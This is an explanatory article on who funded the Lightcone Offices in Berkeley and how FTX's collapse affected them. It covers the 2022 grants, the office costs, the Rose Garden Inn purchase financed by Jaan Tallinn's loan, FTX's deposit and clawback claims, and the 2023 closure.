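# Who paid for the Lightcone Offices, and how the FTX collapse affected them

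## The offices, their costs and the grants that paid for them

The Lightcone Offices were a shared workspace in Berkeley, California, for people trying to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), especially from artificial intelligence. They opened in August 2021 and closed in March 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure (Lightcone), a small non-profit led by Oliver Habryka, ran both the offices and LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The team was previously called LessWrong, and became Lightcone when it expanded beyond running the website.

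Most of the people who worked in the offices came from two overlapping communities. These were the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong, and effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good and put money and careers into them. When Lightcone closed the offices, Habryka and Ben Pace estimated in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) that 500 to 600 people had used them, including guests and party-goers. Habryka later estimated that more than a hundred people had more or less permanent access. Three organisations had their main office there: the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), AI Impacts and Encultured. Participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, used the offices for about two and a half months.

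Lightcone was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley charity known for its workshops on clear thinking. Lightcone was not a registered charity itself, so its donors gave money to CFAR, which held it, accounted for it and reported it to the tax authorities. Lightcone paid CFAR for this service. The arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, is common among small projects because it spares them the work of setting up a charity, but it makes their finances hard for outsiders to see. CFAR files a single tax return that combines Lightcone's income and spending with its own.

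Three funders supplied nearly all of Lightcone's grant income in 2022. Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker funded mostly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs rounds in which a panel recommends grants, and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn pays for most of them. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and had committed $132 million by June, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

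FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors accused its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day of the filing and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its outstanding commitments.

The funders also had some indirect influence on who was invited to the offices. Pace, who handled much of the day-to-day running, wrote that in the final year his decisions about whom to invite had depended mostly on a person's standing in the effective altruism world. He listed major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX as one sign of that standing.

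### What the offices cost

Habryka and Pace published the running costs in March 2023. Rent was about $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000, for a total of $110,000 a month, or $1.32 million a year. Habryka guessed that the time of Lightcone's own staff cost another $75,000 a year, which brings the yearly total to just under $1.4 million. Rent made up 60% of that total, and food and drink 30%. For a hundred regular members, the total comes to roughly $14,000 per member per year, or somewhat less if the membership was larger.

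Members seem to have paid little of the cost, so the offices depended on grants, unlike an ordinary coworking business. Habryka has contrasted the offices with Lightcone's later venue, where Lightcone charges for most things, and said both experiences taught him to charge whenever possible.

Habryka and Pace estimated that the rent was also about one and a half times what it needed to be. Lightcone had started in a WeWork, which lets furnished rooms at short notice, because the team did not yet know whether anyone wanted an office. This let them open within three weeks, whereas an ordinary lease would have taken longer to sign and bound them for one to two years. They then spent about a year working out where to move for the long term, and for much of that time they wanted to be able to leave within two months. If the estimate is right, a conventional lease would have cost about $47,000 a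 month, and the flexibility cost about $23,000 a month, or $280,000 a year. That extra cost was defensible while Lightcone was testing demand. It looks harder to justify for the year spent deciding where to move, though an organisation that expected to move at any moment had few cheaper choices.

In mid-2023 Habryka gave a prospective donor a breakdown of Lightcone's spending over the previous year, which listed a larger figure, $2.25 million, for "Lightcone Offices & Lighthouses". The Lighthouses were a separate scheme of rented houses, for which Lightcone paid the rent, the cleaners and the repairs. The figure also includes half the salary of one core staff member and a contractor for twelve months. Subtracting the $1.4 million leaves about $850,000 for the houses and anything else the earlier list omitted.

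Even this subtraction is rough. If "the last year" meant the twelve months to mid-2023, the offices were open for only about nine of them and would have cost little more than $1 million, raising the remainder to about $1.2 million. Habryka did not publish a split between offices and houses. The $1.4 million is the better measure of the offices' annual cost, and the $2.25 million is best read as the cost of the offices and housing together.

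Either way, the offices accounted for less than half of Lightcone's spending. The same breakdown lists $1.2 million for LessWrong and $800,000 for administration and smaller projects. Most of the rest of the $10.5 million total went to renovating the hotel Lightcone had bought to replace the rented rooms.

### The grants of 2022

Habryka has published a list of Lightcone's income for 2022. The table leaves out one item from that list, a construction loan from Tallinn for the hotel, because Lightcone has to repay it.

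| Funder | Grants, by the month in Habryka's list | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.5 million (August) | $4.5 million | 47% |
| FTX Future Fund | $2 million (February), $0.5 million (August), $1.5 million (November) | $4 million | 42% |
| SFF | $1 million (November) | $1 million | 11% |
| All three | | $9.5 million | 100% |

The list is one man's summary, but CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 provides a check on it. The return reports $11.1 million in contributions for the whole charity. The grants in the table would make up about 85% of that, leaving some $1.6 million for CFAR's own work and other projects it sponsored. CFAR attributed a similar share of its spending to the "Lightcone project", $9.0 million of its $9.9 million in programme expenses. The two sources were not designed to match, and a charity may record a two-year grant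 differently from how its recipient thinks of it, but they leave little room for a fourth large donor.

The months are less reliable than the amounts. Open Philanthropy (2023) dates its grant to September 2022, a month later than Habryka does. The dates for the Future Fund's money also appear to differ from Habryka's. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, a news report drawing on court filings, puts the payment of the $2 million in March and the approval of the $1.5 million in October. The October date matters a little because a grant listed under "November" might suggest that FTX was still approving money for Lightcone in the month it failed.

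SFF's $1 million was effectively Tallinn's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists him as the source, CFAR as the receiving charity and general support of Lightcone as the purpose. SFF had already awarded Lightcone $400,000 of it as a "speculation grant", which SFF can make before a round is complete and then deducts from the final sum. In the same round Tallinn also supported two of the offices' tenants, AI Impacts with $546,000 and FAR with $524,000. Free office space subsidised organisations like these on top of their own grants.

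The shares in the table also depend on the period each grant was meant to cover. Open Philanthropy describes its $4.5 million as two grants "over two years". If half of that belongs to the first year, the comparable income falls to $7.25 million, and the Future Fund's share rises from 42% to 55%. The 55% figure is probably too high, since the FTX money may also have been meant to last beyond a year, and Habryka's list does not give the periods. Still, FTX may well have been Lightcone's largest funder by money available for a single year, even though Open Philanthropy ranks first in the table.

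### Which grant paid the rent

Both large funders knew that they were supporting the offices. Open Philanthropy gave its money for general support and cited "running the Lightcone offices and the LessWrong forum" as examples of Lightcone's work. The Future Fund's public description of its February grant also mentioned the office space.

None of these funders can be singled out as having paid the rent, because they gave general support grants, which an organisation can spend as it chooses. A funder that mentions the offices in such a grant is describing the recipient's work, not setting money aside for the offices. Once a charity holds several such grants, there is no fact about which funder's money went to the landlord. Lightcone could have paid the rent from Open Philanthropy's money and its programmers from FTX's, or the other way round, with no difference to the offices or the forum.

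The size of a grant also does not establish what would have happened without it. An organisation that loses a grant cuts whatever it values least or can stop most easily, which may not be what the funder had in mind. Lightcone could have cut spending elsewhere, since it had a renovation under way that cost several times as much as the offices.

The offices cost $1.4 million a year, much less than the Future Fund gave Lightcone in 2022 and less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave. Either funder's money alone could have paid for the offices for a year if Lightcone had spent it on nothing else, but SFF's $1 million would not have been enough.

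Between the first Future Fund grant and Open Philanthropy's grant in August or September, the only new income on Habryka's list is from FTX. Six months of the offices cost about $700,000, so the $2 million was more than enough to cover them, and Lightcone also had any money left from the year before. FTX probably paid for a larger share of the offices in the spring and summer of 2022 than over the full year, and a smaller share in the autumn, after Open Philanthropy's money arrived.

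If a year's running costs are divided in proportion to the grants, the Future Fund's 42% share comes to a little under $600,000. This split is an accounting convention and doesn't show which funders kept the offices open.

The FTX estate (the bankrupt companies and the people managing them for the creditors) alleged in a lawsuit that the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent, had paid grants directly from bank accounts that held customers' money (Fortune, 2023). The estate later demanded repayment from CFAR and Lightcone as well.

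### Before the FTX money

The offices had been open for about six months when the Future Fund launched, so it cannot have paid for their start. Published grant records show four grants to the team in 2021, all for general support:

- In May 2021, three months before the opening, Open Philanthropy recommended $460,000 for LessWrong. The entry in Good Ventures' *LessWrong* (2021) extends the grant to the team's work on other "community websites and projects".
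- In the first half of the year Tallinn gave $1,055,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). The recipient is still called LessWrong there, with CFAR as the receiving charity.
- In the second half there were two grants, by then in the name of Lightcone: $380,000 from Tallinn and $500,000 from The Casey and Family Foundation. Both are in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

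Together they total $2.4 million, and Tallinn's share is 60%. SFF's figures are recommendations, and SFF warned that some might fall through for practical reasons. Habryka was also one of the six people recommending grants in both 2021 rounds. Under SFF's procedure, each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant. The funders decide how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the result. The two announcements contain no rule for recommenders who run an applicant organization, but SFF published Habryka's name as a recommender, so the overlap was public.

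None of the four grants mentions an office. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2021 describes "a research center and office" with seminars and visitor programmes for researchers from CFAR and other groups. This is very likely the Lightcone Offices, or includes them. The return's figure for rent and other occupancy costs, $835,490, covers all of CFAR for the whole year. Five months at the later rent of $70,000 a month would account for $350,000 of it. CFAR's contributions rose from $1.6 million in 2020 to $4.4 million in 2021. The public return does not name donors, but the four grants, together with $1.2 million that Tallinn gave to CFAR itself, could explain about $3.6 million of the 2021 figure.

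The records don't show who paid the rent between August 2021 and February 2022, but they do show that the team could have paid it without an unknown backer. Seven months at the later rates would have cost about $800,000, a third of the $2.4 million in grants, though those grants also had to support LessWrong. CFAR as a whole ended 2021 with a surplus of $830,000 for the year and about $2.75 million in cash and savings. Tallinn is the most likely source of the bulk of the early rent, simply because he gave the most.

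## The hotel bought to replace the rented offices

Lightcone settled on the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel near the University of California campus in Berkeley, as a permanent home for the offices. It planned to buy and renovate the hotel and, as Pace put it in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, "transplant the office to the Rose Garden Inn" from the floors Lightcone rented at WeWork. Lightcone started the purchase and renovation while FTX was still paying out grants. By the time it gave up the move in January 2023, it had bought the hotel and taken on a large debt.

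Habryka had known the hotel since about 2014, when CFAR held workshops there. In *Bits and bricks*, a podcast interview with Patrick McKenzie, he described it as five buildings around a courtyard. He guessed that about half of the rooms began as porches that an earlier owner had walled in before building a new porch outside. JLL's sale brochure, *Rose Garden Inn*, listed 40 rooms and existing permission to add 17 more. The hotel had about 20,000 square feet indoors, compared with 14,000 on two WeWork floors, and Lightcone meant to use it for offices, retreats and events. Lightcone later opened the site as a campus named Lighthaven.

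The original argument for buying the hotel was financial. Habryka wrote in June 2023 that the purchase had seemed to make sense even when compared only with renting office space at Lightcone's existing location.

### The loan from Jaan Tallinn

In one transaction, Tallinn lent Lightcone the whole purchase price and most of the money it expected to need for construction. Lightcone pays him about 5% a year on the loan.

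| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the hotel | $16.5 million | $825,000 |
| Construction | $3.3 million | $165,000 |
| Total | $19.8 million | $990,000 |

Habryka usually rounds these totals to $20 million and $1 million. The interest alone was more than the $840,000 a year that Lightcone had been paying in rent, based on the monthly figure it published.

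The formal lender was Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company that Tallinn owns. A LessWrong user found the name in county property records and asked in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* why Lightcone had not gone to a more ordinary lender. The same user noticed Slimrock in a list of creditors in the FTX bankruptcy. The listing is consistent with Slimrock having had money on the exchange, and it is not evidence that FTX had a share in the loan.

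Lightcone pledged the hotel as security, so Slimrock can take the property if Lightcone stops paying. Habryka described the debt in early 2023 as roughly $16 million "or-a-hotel". He also pointed out that Tallinn had made the loan specifically for this property, so Lightcone could not have spent the $20 million on something else. But Lightcone had to pay the interest every year, from rental income or from the same grants that paid for everything else.

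### FTX's deposit and its encouragement

FTX covered the $1 million deposit for the Rose Garden Inn. In the United States, a neutral company usually holds such a deposit in escrow until the sale closes. According to the complaint the FTX estate filed in 2024, the money went directly to the title company in two payments of $500,000, on 13 July and 18 August 2022. It came from an account of North Dimension, a company linked to FTX.

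The estate's lawyers called the deposit a loan, due for repayment once Lightcone had its financing, and said nobody had repaid it, Protos reported. Habryka agrees that the money was supposed to go back to FTX. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the refund fell due just as FTX was collapsing. Habryka says his contacts at FTX were gone and the escrow company could not reach North Dimension at its usual address. After a few weeks, the escrow company asked Lightcone how to return the money, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had. The deposit was still with the title company in 2024, when the estate included it in its claim.

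Habryka has said that no FTX funds went into the purchase. The size of Tallinn's loan supports this, because it matches the full price. If the deposit had counted towards the price, Lightcone would have needed to borrow only $15.5 million. The deposit still let Lightcone secure the hotel over the summer without tying up $1 million of its own money, which was half of what the Future Fund had granted it that spring.

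FTX's influence on the project went beyond the deposit. In his November 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that FTX never gave money directly for the campus but "encouraged us to expand aggressively". He therefore never intended the campus to break even, and originally projected a shortfall of $1 million a year for donors to cover. Even with that loss, the campus could be cheaper than the rented offices, which cost $1.4 million a year and brought in little or nothing. In its complaint, the FTX estate alleged closer involvement, saying that the FTX Foundation and CFAR had discussed the purchase throughout 2022 as a retreat centre for effective altruists. The estate had an interest in tying FTX to a valuable building.

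Habryka later judged that, in hindsight, the project would have made sense even without FTX, but that nobody would have taken the risk of funding it in advance. He added that it could easily have gone much worse. Tallinn was the one with $20 million at stake, but Habryka's description of fundraising before the collapse makes his claim more plausible. He told McKenzie that the first funder he convinced would often cover close to the whole budget, trusting that other funders were doing the same for other projects. A lender in that environment could reasonably expect somebody to keep Lightcone solvent, and the Future Fund was new, rich and urging it to grow. Still, Habryka is guessing what other people would have done, and Tallinn has not given his own account of why he lent the money.

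### Owning compared with renting

In June 2023, in reply to a prospective donor's question, Habryka estimated that the hotel would cost about $1.15 million a year. He compared this with the rate of about $1.2 million a year that Lightcone had paid for two WeWork floors during most of the summer of 2022. That rate is well above the $840,000 a year implied by the rent he and Pace had published in March 2023. He did not explain the difference, but Lightcone may have rented less space at other times.

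He did not set out the sum line by line, but the assumptions he gave come close to reproducing it:

- **Renovation:** about $3.5 million of construction spending had not raised the property's value. Spread over seven years, his guess at how long the venue would be in use, it comes to $500,000 a year.
- **Upkeep:** $700,000 a year.
- **Interest:** about $1 million a year.
- **Appreciation:** a property worth about $19 million, rising 5% a year, gains $950,000, which he subtracted.

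The result is $1.25 million, near enough to his figure given the rounding.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the last item, because the assumed appreciation cancels nearly all of the interest. If the hotel appreciated at 3% a year, it would cost about $1.6 million, and if its value stayed flat, it would cost $2.2 million, far more than WeWork. Habryka later guessed that most buyers might pay only about $15 million, less than Lightcone paid, since they would turn the place back into an ordinary hotel and discard most of the improvements. He preferred a value of $20 million because he thought another operator could also run it as a venue for weddings or corporate events, but he conceded that reasonable people could disagree.

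Lightcone also could not use the building's appreciation to pay its bills unless it sold the building or borrowed against it. Interest and upkeep came to $1.7 million a year in cash, before any income from renting out the space. Even if owning was cheaper over the long run, it required more cash each year than the WeWork floors did, which was a bad trade for an organisation that had just lost a major funder.

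A commenter who had looked for offices in Berkeley earlier that year objected to using WeWork as the benchmark. WeWork charges a substantial premium for short leases on serviced offices, whereas ordinary landlords in Berkeley were asking $3.25 to $3.75 per square foot per month. For 20,000 square feet, that is $780,000 to $900,000 a year, and a tenant willing to sign for several years could probably negotiate a lower rent. The commenter acknowledged that the hotel's outdoor space, freedom to alter the rooms and mixed-use zoning might make up the difference.

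| Option | Cost per year | Indoor space | Cost per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose Garden Inn, Habryka's estimate | $1.15 million | 20,000 sq ft | $58 |
| Two WeWork floors | $1.2 million | 14,000 sq ft | $86 |
| Ordinary lease at asking prices | $780,000–$900,000 | 20,000 sq ft | $39–$45 |

Habryka replied that he had used WeWork because that was what Lightcone was paying, and that his estimate included utilities and servicing, which an ordinary lease would not. He also accepted $800,000 to $900,000 as a reasonable comparison, and expected an ordinary lease to cost much less than WeWork even with servicing added.

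The objection seems right about office space. Buying the hotel was a better deal than Lightcone's expensive rental, but probably not better than the lease it could have signed instead. The hotel also offered bedrooms, gardens and room for events, so the case for buying it depended on wanting those as well as desks.

Habryka also noted that his estimate left out the investment returns Tallinn gave up. Tallinn was earning 5% on money that Habryka guessed had been making him 10% to 20% a year in other investments. On $20 million, the difference is $1 million to $3 million a year, enough to at least double the cost of the hotel. Lightcone does not bear that cost, but other organisations might, because Tallinn gives much of his money to the same causes. Habryka tentatively thought Tallinn gained more by moving some of his wealth out of cryptocurrency than he lost in returns, but acknowledged that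 this one item could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

By late 2024 he had made a rougher comparison based on actual spending. Lightcone had put about $3 million of grant money into the renovation and lost another $1.5 million running the campus. The rented offices would have cost around $2 million over the same period, so the hotel had left Lightcone about $2.5 million worse off, assuming the property was worth the $20 million owed on it.

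### What the renovation cost

The hotel needed more work than Habryka had expected, mainly because of mould and water damage. He later placed the final cost at around the 85th percentile of his estimates. He told McKenzie that he had learned to find mould by lying on the floor in different parts of the building and noticing where he got a headache.

Lightcone planned the work around Berkeley's permit rules. Habryka put the average wait for approval of commercial construction at a year and a half, but repairs were exempt, and most of what the hotel needed counted as repairs. The team worked out in detail what it could do under that exemption and gave up some larger changes that Habryka would have liked. Waiting eighteen months would have cost about $1.5 million in interest on the loan.

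In mid-2023 Habryka reported $6.25 million in renovation spending over the previous year, including pay for two core staff and two contractors. He estimated that the work had added $3.2 million to the property's value. Tallinn's construction loan covered $3.3 million of the spending, leaving Lightcone to cover nearly $3 million. Habryka expected to spend another $700,000 before the work was finished.

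He later gave a higher total of $7 million to $8 million, but this includes $1.2 million for a neighbouring property that Lightcone bought outright. Without that property, the range is $5.8 million to $6.8 million, which agrees with the earlier figure and with the "approximately $6M" in his 2024 appeal. He attributed about $3.5 million of the higher total to Tallinn's loan and most of the remaining $3 million to SFF and Open Philanthropy. The share from SFF and Open Philanthropy is hard to verify, because Lightcone's grants were for general support and FTX money may also have paid some of the builders.

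The $3 million would have paid for the rented offices for about two years, whoever's grants they were. Habryka acknowledged in June 2023 that the project had cut into the funding Lightcone received in 2022, and that without the project, Lightcone would still have had plenty of money in the bank. By the time FTX failed, Lightcone had spent its FTX grants or committed them in contracts, and it still had renovation bills to pay. Habryka wrote that Lightcone had completely run out of money once it paid those bills in early 2023, and that it stayed in the red until about the third quarter of that year.

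## The decision to close the offices after FTX failed

On 26 January 2023, eleven weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Lightcone told the people who used the offices that it would close them. Pace posted the announcement on the offices' internal chat, and Lightcone published it that March in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. The offices' last day was 24 March.

Lightcone also dropped the plan to move the offices to the hotel. Pace wrote that Habryka had decided, with his agreement, on "a clean break", so that Lightcone could rethink its relationship with the effective altruism world and change what it built. Pace had spent the previous few weeks interviewing the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users about how a closure would affect them. So Lightcone was probably well on the way to deciding by early January, less than two months after the bankruptcy.

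Pace thought eight weeks' notice was enough for the organisations to make new plans and for SERI MATS to finish its mentorships. For anyone who wanted to stay, he offered an introduction to WeWork, which charged $1,000 to $6,000 a month for a room, depending on the number of desks. The Lighthouses, where visitors could stay for up to three weeks, were to close when their leases ended, and one already had.

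FTX's failure could have destroyed Habryka's confidence in the people the offices served, left Lightcone unable to pay for the offices, or done both. Either effect could have led to the closure, and the dates fit both explanations.

### Lost trust

Habryka's stated reason for closing the offices was that he had lost trust in the community around them. He had always assumed that the community was roughly on track to solve the problems it cared about, so giving it more resources would do good. He wrote in the announcement that he had doubted this "even before FTX", and that his trust had greatly declined over the previous year, "with a substantial boost by the FTX collapse". He now thought Lightcone was likely enough to be doing harm that he could not justify the effort and money it spent on helping the community grow.

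When someone on the chat asked how an office could be harmful, Habryka gave FTX as the obvious example of community-building gone wrong. He thought the attitudes behind it, such as a lax attitude to honesty and a readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results, were not far from normal in the wider community. He added that he could judge the character of the leaders of Anthropic, an AI company, only marginally better than he could judge that of FTX's leaders. The collapse seems to have mattered to him mostly as evidence about everyone else he was supporting.

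To explain his earlier doubts, Habryka reposted a long message he had written in October 2022. Most of it is about AI research, but parts concern money and the offices. He thought the "inner circle" dynamics of the Bay Area community had got a lot worse since Lightcone and Constellation, another Berkeley workspace, appeared and "a lot more money and status" arrived. He worried that founding the offices had been a mistake in this respect. He had given in to social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and he thought this was probably a terrible decision. More generally, he feared that much of his work over the past few years had been bad for the world. He also suspected that some of this was just alienation, because he had liked his surroundings better before they started becoming more professional.

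The message is good evidence that the doubts came before FTX's bankruptcy. Only Habryka's own note dates it to October, but the message never mentions FTX, which would be a strange omission in a list of complaints about this community written after the bankruptcy. Pace's recollection in the comments on the closure post also fits. He wrote that for about the last six months of the offices, or from around late September 2022, the team had thought it would probably do something quite different afterwards.

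However, the October message contains no proposal to close the offices, and on 4 November Lightcone completed the purchase of the hotel that was supposed to house them. The purchase is not a clear sign of confidence, because withdrawing at that point might have been expensive. Still, Lightcone kept its plan to move the offices despite Habryka's doubts in October, but had dropped it by the end of January. The obvious change in between was the collapse of FTX, which probably turned those doubts into a decision to close the offices, or at least brought the decision forward.

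Pace later explained that he had wanted to move on mainly because he thought Lightcone could do something better with its time, whereas Habryka wanted to question whether the offices were helping at all. Pace thought he needed to spend at least 20% of his week in a space, and ideally about half, to notice problems and improve its culture. Doing that at two locations took a lot of the team's attention. This is a good reason to leave WeWork once Lightcone owned a hotel elsewhere in Berkeley, but it does not explain why the offices could not move to the hotel.

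Pace's complaint about admissions helps explain the decision, because the same members would have moved to the new building. He had come to believe that inviting people for their standing and their funders had let in more and more people who did not care much about ethics and had not done great work. He thought some newcomers had simply noticed how much money funders were handing out on trust. One person he interviewed often could not tell whether a newcomer was interested in the research or trying to work out how to get rewarded.

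A reader of the closure post asked how offices could contribute to another disaster like FTX. Pace imagined a charismatic person with terrible ethics who gets in because of a good reputation, recruits talented people who expect to do good, and then uses them for something corrupt. The reader objected that Bankman-Fried's reputation came from his money, not from his charm in community spaces. Pace disagreed, saying that Bankman-Fried had spent years around the community, held ethical views that its members found sophisticated, and persuaded respected people to work with him and fund him. Pace expected that if the offices had existed five years earlier, when Bankman-Fried was starting Alameda, Lightcone would have let him work there.

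That is a guess about something that never happened, but it is plausible because Pace was admitting people largely on reputation and funding. It is also the clearest link between the FTX collapse and the closure. Lightcone had relied on other people's judgement, including funders', to decide whom to help, and FTX showed how badly that judgement could fail.

Habryka still held to this reasoning around the start of 2025, when he wrote that the hotel had 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, and that he would feel at least very conflicted about providing the same services to everyone the old offices had supported. Lightcone was also short of money then, so the small number of residents is weak evidence by itself. But he attributed the number to whom he felt good about supporting, and he expected the group to grow very slowly.

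### Lack of money

Another reader wondered whether the offices closed partly because of their cost, which the reader put at about $185,000 a month. The published figures come to about $116,000 a month, so the reader seems to have counted Lightcone's yearly estimate for staff time as a monthly one. Pace replied that he did not think cost "had that much to do with the decision". He expected Open Philanthropy thought the offices were worth the money and would have kept funding them at that price.

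Pace took part in the decision, so his statement about Lightcone's motives carries some weight, but his statement about Open Philanthropy is a prediction about how another organization would spend its money. He wrote in the same discussion that he had long been used to a world with two multi-billion-dollar funders who could not find enough to spend their money on. He presumably meant Open Philanthropy and FTX. FTX no longer existed, so he may still have been overestimating how easy it was to raise money.

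The reader also argued that the money could do more elsewhere. If the offices made 30 full-time workers a third more productive, they added the equivalent of ten people, while the same sum could pay for the salaries, lodging and desks of 50 people in Europe. Pace answered that people given free money mostly produce nothing useful, or drift towards whatever already gets rewarded. He thought free offices were only worthwhile in a community that already had teams doing good work. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because whether the offices were worth $1.4 million a year depended on how good the community was, and Habryka had stopped believing in it.

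Open Philanthropy's behaviour after the collapse gives some reason to doubt Pace's prediction. In November 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its longtermist grants (those meant to improve the long-run future, mostly by reducing existential risk), announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments. The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. He expected that projects which had relied on FTX would now need money from Open Philanthropy, and that it would have to turn down more projects as a result. Open Philanthropy also had less to give, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. Moskovitz had co-founded Meta as Facebook.

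Open Philanthropy promised that during the pause it would still honour existing commitments, consider urgent requests and provide money where a core grantee would otherwise face a costly disruption. Lightcone's two-year grant of $4.5 million from September was an existing commitment, so the pause did not cancel it. But Lightcone's money ran out in early 2023, so unless Open Philanthropy was paying in instalments, Lightcone had spent the whole grant within a few months. It needed new funding, which the pause made uncertain.

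The pause was over by the time Pace announced the closure. Four days after the announcement, on 30 January, Karnofsky (2023) reported in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that the pause had stopped applying about a month earlier. Lightcone may have learned this sooner through its contacts at Open Philanthropy, but it may also have decided to close the offices while the pause was still in effect.

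Open Philanthropy had used the time to set a higher standard for grants. Its staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and worked out how far down the list they could afford to fund. Karnofsky estimated that 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending over that period would clearly still qualify and that 70% would qualify under certain conditions, and he suggested 55% as a reasonable single figure. The staff sometimes ranked parts of one grant separately, because the first million dollars may do much more good than the second. Lightcone could therefore have kept its funding for LessWrong and lost some of the rest.

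Karnofsky did not publish individual rankings, so there is no way to tell where the offices ranked. He also expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. The pause and the new standard show that Lightcone could not count on a renewal, not that Open Philanthropy would have refused one. Pace may well have been right about this in January 2023.

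The best evidence for a shortage of money is Habryka's statement that Lightcone ran out and then spent months in the red. He said this in 2024 while explaining why he had not returned FTX's money, so he had a reason to stress how little Lightcone had. But he had already described funding as tight in June 2023, well before the FTX estate sued. "Early 2023" could mean before or after the announcement, but the order matters less because Habryka must have had a fair idea in January of the coming renovation bills.

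Keeping the offices open at WeWork until the end of September would have cost Lightcone $110,000 a month, adding nearly $700,000 to its bills when it was already in debt. Lightcone would have struggled to pay this even if Habryka had had no doubts about the community.

Moving the offices to the hotel would have been much cheaper than keeping them at WeWork. Lightcone was already paying interest and upkeep on the hotel, so the extra cost would have been mainly food, drink and contractors, which came to $40,000 a month at WeWork, plus any lost income from renting out the rooms. Lack of money therefore explains the end of the WeWork lease better than it explains the cancelled move. Habryka's loss of trust is a more convincing reason for cancelling the move. He and Pace gave that reason at the time, the October message supports it, and neither of them mentioned a shortage of money in the announcement.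 Habryka probably wasn't hiding a shortage from the tenants, since he was open about Lightcone's need for money when he asked the public for it less than five months later.

### The shortfall of 2023

In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, published in June 2023, Habryka asked donors for $3 million to $6 million to cover the next twelve months. He wrote that funding had been "quite tight" since the collapse of FTX. Two people who read a draft were confused, because Lightcone had just announced Lightspeed Grants, which promised to give away $5 million within two months. Habryka explained that this money belonged to Tallinn and other funders, and that Lightcone only recommended how to spend it.

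The range was so wide mostly because of possible clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers money the company paid out before it failed. Habryka thought there were good arguments that Lightcone owed FTX's creditors about $1.5 million, and that they might ask for up to $4 million, though he did not know whether or when they would. A commenter warned that saying this in public might encourage a lawsuit. Habryka replied that he had thought about it for a few hours, consulted CFAR and decided to be open.

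Without any clawback, he expected to need $3 million. Adding the $1.5 million gives $4.5 million, the middle of the range. The full $4 million would have brought the total to $7 million, more than he was asking for.

His forecast can be compared with the spending he reported for the previous year, which excludes $3.2 million of renovations that he thought had raised the hotel's value.

| | Year to mid-2023 | Forecast for the following year |
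|---|---|---|
| Renovation | $3.05 million | $0.7 million |
| Offices and Lighthouses | $2.25 million | none |
| LessWrong, other staff, upkeep and administration | $2.0 million | $2.3 million |
| Interest on the hotel loan | not listed | $1.0 million |
| Income from renting out the hotel | not listed | −$1.0 million |
| Total | $7.3 million | $3.0 million |

Habryka grouped the items differently in the two years, so the comparison is approximate. It roughly matches the fall from $8 million a year to $3 million that he later described in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. More than half of the reduction came from finishing the renovation, and most of the rest from closing the offices and the houses. Spending on everything else went up slightly. Whatever Habryka's motives were in January, the closure was by far the largest cut Lightcone made to its regular work.

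Lightcone still provided some office space, since its budget for the hotel included running offices there. It also planned to earn money from the hotel. If donations fell far short, Habryka expected to rent out more of it, and in the worst case Lightcone would have defaulted on Tallinn's loan and sold the building. He told one potential donor that, because of the organisation's debts and earlier commitments, additional money that year would affect whether Lightcone survived more than it would pay for any specific programme. He was referring at least in part to the hotel, so Lightcone's own expansion threatened its survival, as did the loss of FTX.

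Individual donors covered much of the gap. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency companies Ripple and Stellar, each gave $1 million in 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Together they gave $2.15 million, about 70% of what Habryka had said Lightcone needed before any clawback. SFF also gave Lightcone money that year, though Habryka recalled that it was barely enough to cover existing debts.

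In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants, worth $2.96 million over two years. One was $2.59 million for LessWrong and for exploring new projects, and the other was a $370,000 "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Together they came to $1.48 million a year, a third less than the yearly rate of the 2022 grant. The larger grant, about $1.3 million a year, was close to what LessWrong alone had cost. The exit grant would have paid for the old offices for about three months.

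These grants are a reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying for the offices for long. They are weaker evidence about January 2023, because Open Philanthropy made them nine months later, for an organisation that no longer ran the offices. Habryka has said that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy's staff told him "out of the blue" that they were interested only in LessWrong. He also said they had never asked what the other projects would cost. He was particularly disappointed about Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone's work for SFF, though he conceded that it was not crazy of Open Philanthropy to leave these to Tallinn.

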